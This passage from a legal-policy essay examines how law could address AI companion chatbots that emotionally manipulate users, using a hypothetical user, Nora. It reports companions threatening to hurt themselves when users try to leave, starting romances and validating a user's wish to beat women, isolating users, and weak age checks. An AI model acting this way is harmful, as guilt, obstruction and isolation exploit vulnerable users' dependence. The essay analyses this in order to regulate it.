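Tests by the clinic and BEUC show why a crisis protocol isn't enough. From early December 2025 to the end of January 2026, their researchers posed as a different vulnerable user on each of three apps. When the user on Replika confirmed that he had suicidal thoughts, the app sent helplines and other emergency resources. But it also started romantic scenes itself, and when he said that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings. An app could handle a suicidal user as these laws require and still draw users into an escalating romance. Because the researchers used a different persona on each app, the results don't support a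 ranking of the apps.

The tests also exposed weak age checks. Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI turned away a user who gave too young an age, but then let the user register with the same email address by giving an older age. Replika blocked the address.

OpenAI's voluntary rules address relationships more fully than any of the three regimes. Under these rules, ChatGPT should respect users' ties to other people and respond to emotional reliance. The company has also built systems that move a user in severe distress to a less emotive model. Fraser and colleagues consider this the most advanced approach so far, but note that outsiders can't enforce it or see how consistently OpenAI applies it. OpenAI also admits that it has trouble detecting distress reliably.

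Chinese regulators went further in their draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025. The draft required emotional companions to offer an easy way to exit, forbade them to obstruct a user who wanted to leave, and required them to stop promptly when the user asked by button or keyword. These provisions would have covered Nora's case almost exactly. The ban on inducing emotional dependence, in force since July 2026, is much broader.

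Whether Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on how the app is built. The act applies to search services and to services on which users share content with each other. An app on which people publish characters for others is probably covered, but Replika isn't, because its users can't share what it generates. ChatGPT is covered only for the results it takes from a search index. Apps that can generate pornography must check users' ages in any case. McGlynn and colleagues support proposals to bring all chatbots under the act. Even then, Ofcom, the regulator, could fine a company up to 10 percent of its global revenue but would not investigate Nora's complaint or compensate her.

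### Product liability, negligence and consumer law

To get compensation, Nora would probably have to argue that the app was a defective product or that the company was careless. The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, decided which of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI could continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She allowed the claims for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices to proceed, and dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

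Nora's lawyers could therefore focus on the app's design more than on the sentence "I'll hurt myself". The app had no way to end a role-play for good, did not detect that a user had said goodbye three times, and had nobody to read her email. Lawyers can prove each of these flaws without deciding what a language model intends. The Garcia ruling gives this approach only limited support, because it came from a trial court at an early stage of a case that later settled. No appeal court has reviewed it, and other judges need not follow it.

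In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears to cover only physical products, so a chatbot could count as defective if it came in a teddy bear but probably not if it ran on a phone. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has been reviewing this. A negligence claim would require a court to recognize, for the first time, that chatbot companies owe their users a duty of care. Several of the experts that McGlynn and colleagues interviewed thought this relatively likely, by analogy with manufacturers and their customers. Nora's diagnosis would then matter a great deal, because this kind of claim fails without a recognized psychiatric illness, and ordinary distress or emotional dependence may not count as one.

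EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to apply a new directive that explicitly treats software as a product. It covers medically recognized damage to psychological health, and it allows courts to presume a causal link when technical complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The directive applies only to products put on the market after that date, so it would help future users more than Nora.

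Consumer law may suit her case better than laws written for AI. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive practices that impair a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A companion that says it will suffer if a subscriber leaves puts similar pressure on her. The ban wouldn't apply literally, since the character has no livelihood, but it shows that legislators have long been willing to prohibit using guilt to sell, whatever the seller's motives. The clinic and BEUC consider the directive outdated for online services, partly because it judges most practices by their effect on a reasonably well-informed "average consumer", who presumably wouldn't worry about a program's feelings. The directive applies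 a stricter test to practices aimed at an identifiable vulnerable group.

American states rely on consumer law too, as Kentucky does in its suit against Character.AI. A state can generally sue over the difference between what a company promised and what it sold, without proving that a particular message made a particular person ill. It can also ask a court to order changes. But a penalty paid to the state doesn't compensate the user.

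If the company had used Nora's chats to keep her engaged, English data protection law might also help. The High Court recently found that gambling companies had broken this law by using a man's data to encourage him to gamble more. The judge held that consent must be especially clear when the use of someone's data relies on their already compromised autonomy and undermines it further. McGlynn and colleagues see a parallel with companions, and it is a good one if there is proof that the company tailored messages to people who were already attached.

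### A new offence

McGlynn and colleagues, who think that the abuse vocabulary applies literally, propose a crime of "dangerous deployment" rather than a law against abusive chatbots. A person or company would commit it by making available a chatbot with a substantial risk of generating certain kinds of content, including content that causes or contributes to serious physical or psychological harm to a user. Prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind. Defendants could avoid conviction by showing that they had taken all reasonable steps, such as testing before release, rolling the chatbot out gradually, checking users' ages and fixing problems promptly. The maximum sentence would be five years, and victims could also sue.

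They are modelled on crimes such as dangerous driving, and on the Bribery Act 2010, under which a company is guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it had adequate procedures. These are good precedents for basing blame on indifference instead of hostility, and Nora's unanswered email would be useful evidence under such a law.

The draft is too broad, however. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI figures showing that ChatGPT has more than a million conversations a week that involve suicidal thoughts or plans. At that scale, any popular assistant runs a substantial risk of contributing to serious harm, even if it helps far more people than it hurts. Nearly every large provider would meet the definition, and its guilt would depend entirely on the defence. "Deploy" also includes creating a chatbot, so the person who wrote a possessive character as a hobby might be committing a crime.

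The draft is also unclear about who must prove what. According to the explanation, a company need only produce enough evidence that it took reasonable steps, after which prosecutors must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. But the wording of the offence requires the defendant to *prove* that it took those steps, which would normally be a heavier burden. The difference matters a great deal for an offence punishable by prison. McGlynn and colleagues offer the text to start a debate, and a redraft could fix these problems.

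They would combine the offence with an AI Safety Act. The act would require companies to assess risks, including the risk of violence against women and girls, publish their findings, and withdraw a harmful service until they had fixed it. Users would gain a right to sue, and an Online Safety Commission could order compensation. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families in several American cases, told them that she judges a bill by whether it would have changed what her clients went through. The commission might help Nora more than the criminal offence would, because she could complain to it without paying a lawyer.

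### Disclosure and a duty of care

Those who think the abuse vocabulary distorts the harm have more reason to favor honesty about what a chatbot is. Existing disclosure rules do this only weakly, because people can know that a companion is software and still respond to it emotionally. Teo and colleagues add that a label does little if the chatbot's behavior contradicts it. Reminding Nora that she is talking to an AI is of limited use if the AI keeps saying that she is hurting it. It might help more if the app dropped the character at that moment and stated that nothing would suffer if she left. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a message would make it easier for a user like her to leave or only upset her.

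The view that the company is the abuser leads most naturally to a duty of care. Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty on companion providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They base this duty on a principle found in many areas of law, that those who profit from other people's reliance owe them something. Specific rules would still apply, but a company couldn't satisfy the duty just by completing a checklist.

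This would help Nora because it doesn't require legislators to have foreseen a companion that threatens to hurt itself. Once users had reported such threats, a court could ask what a reasonable provider would have done about them.

Companies would object that they can't tell in advance what the duty requires or how much they might owe. Fraser and colleagues take this objection seriously. They describe how Britain planned a broad duty of care for online platforms but, under similar pressure, adopted fairly specific rules that protect any company that follows them. They suggest limiting the duty through established legal ideas such as reasonableness.

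Their proposal contains two duties, to take reasonable care and to act in users' best interests, and the vagueness objection is much stronger against the second. Courts have worked out what reasonable care means for carmakers and doctors, and could do so for chatbot companies. A duty to act in users' best interests is closer to what a trustee owes, and it is hard to reconcile with selling affection by subscription. A provider might have to decide whether a lonely man would be better off without the companion he enjoys, and few users would want a company to make that judgment. A duty of reasonable care would be enough in Nora's case.

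### Speech, companionship and causation

In the United States, any of these rules could conflict with the First Amendment. Judge Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was protected speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. A ban on inducing emotional dependence would be vulnerable because it could apply to a sad and possessive character in a story an adult had chosen. A rule requiring the app to stop when the user asks is safer because it doesn't forbid any subject and gives users more control over what they hear.

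Companies will also remove features if a rule is too broad, as Alibaba and ByteDance did in China. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. Teo and colleagues point to research in which companions reduced loneliness, and to users who credit a chatbot with helping to prevent their suicide. For adults at least, legislators should therefore restrict conduct such as threats, but not affection. If a company has to withdraw a feature, Fraser and colleagues recommend doing it gradually and with notice.

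Causation is the most serious difficulty for Nora's own claim. Her chat logs would be good evidence that the threats made her stay, because each attempt to leave ends right after a threat. They would be much weaker evidence that staying made her depressed, since she might have become depressed anyway, or used the app more because she was already unwell. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. McGlynn and colleagues want something similar in Britain, with the burden of proof moving to the company once a claimant has met a lower standard. But such a presumption would only establish that the company's fault led to the threats, and Nora would still have to prove that the threats caused her illness.

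A law can avoid part of this problem by penalizing the conduct itself. California lets anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 claim at least $1,000 per violation, so a user who proves some injury doesn't have to prove how large it was. A regulator enforcing a rule against obstructing users who try to leave wouldn't have to prove that anyone became ill.

### What to borrow from the concept of abuse

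Legislators can take at least three ideas from coercive control: its focus on patterns over time, on leaving, and on isolation. A rule based on them might require a provider to take reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from repeatedly discouraging a user from ending the relationship or seeing other people. Neither these ideas nor the rule refers to the intent of the chatbot or the company.

Leaving is the easiest of the three to write a rule for, because the rule can apply from the moment a user says she is going. A regulator could test apps with simulated break-ups, much as De Freitas and colleagues tested them with farewells. The rule would need an exception for role-play that the user chose, but only if she can always stop it with a word or button.

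A rule against isolation needs more careful wording. If a woman tells a chatbot that her husband reads her messages and has taken her bank card, the chatbot is not isolating her by encouraging her to spend time away from him. A crude filter against criticism of partners could deprive her of good advice. The rule should therefore cover attempts to turn the user away from people in general, or to present the chatbot as a replacement for them, as in ChatGPT's reported messages to Adam Raine about his brother.

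Looking for patterns also intrudes on users' privacy. Somebody has to analyze months of intimate conversation to notice that a user has tried to leave three times. The clinic and BEUC already doubt that emotionally dependent users can validly consent to the processing of such data. A company could reduce the intrusion by counting only a few events, such as farewells followed by pleading, and deleting the counts after a set period.

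The concept of gaslighting is less useful for drafting law. A rule against making users doubt themselves could stop a chatbot from correcting a mistake or questioning a delusion. A safer rule would require chatbots to admit that their records may be wrong, and bar them from blaming a disagreement on the user's memory or sanity without good evidence.

Legislators should leave out phrases such as "in order to control" and "with intent to dominate". A company could answer that its model has no intentions and that its staff never thought about Nora, and both might be true. Intention could still affect the penalty. If documents showed that managers kept the threats because they reduced cancellations, a court would have good reason to punish the company more severely than one that had only failed to read its email.
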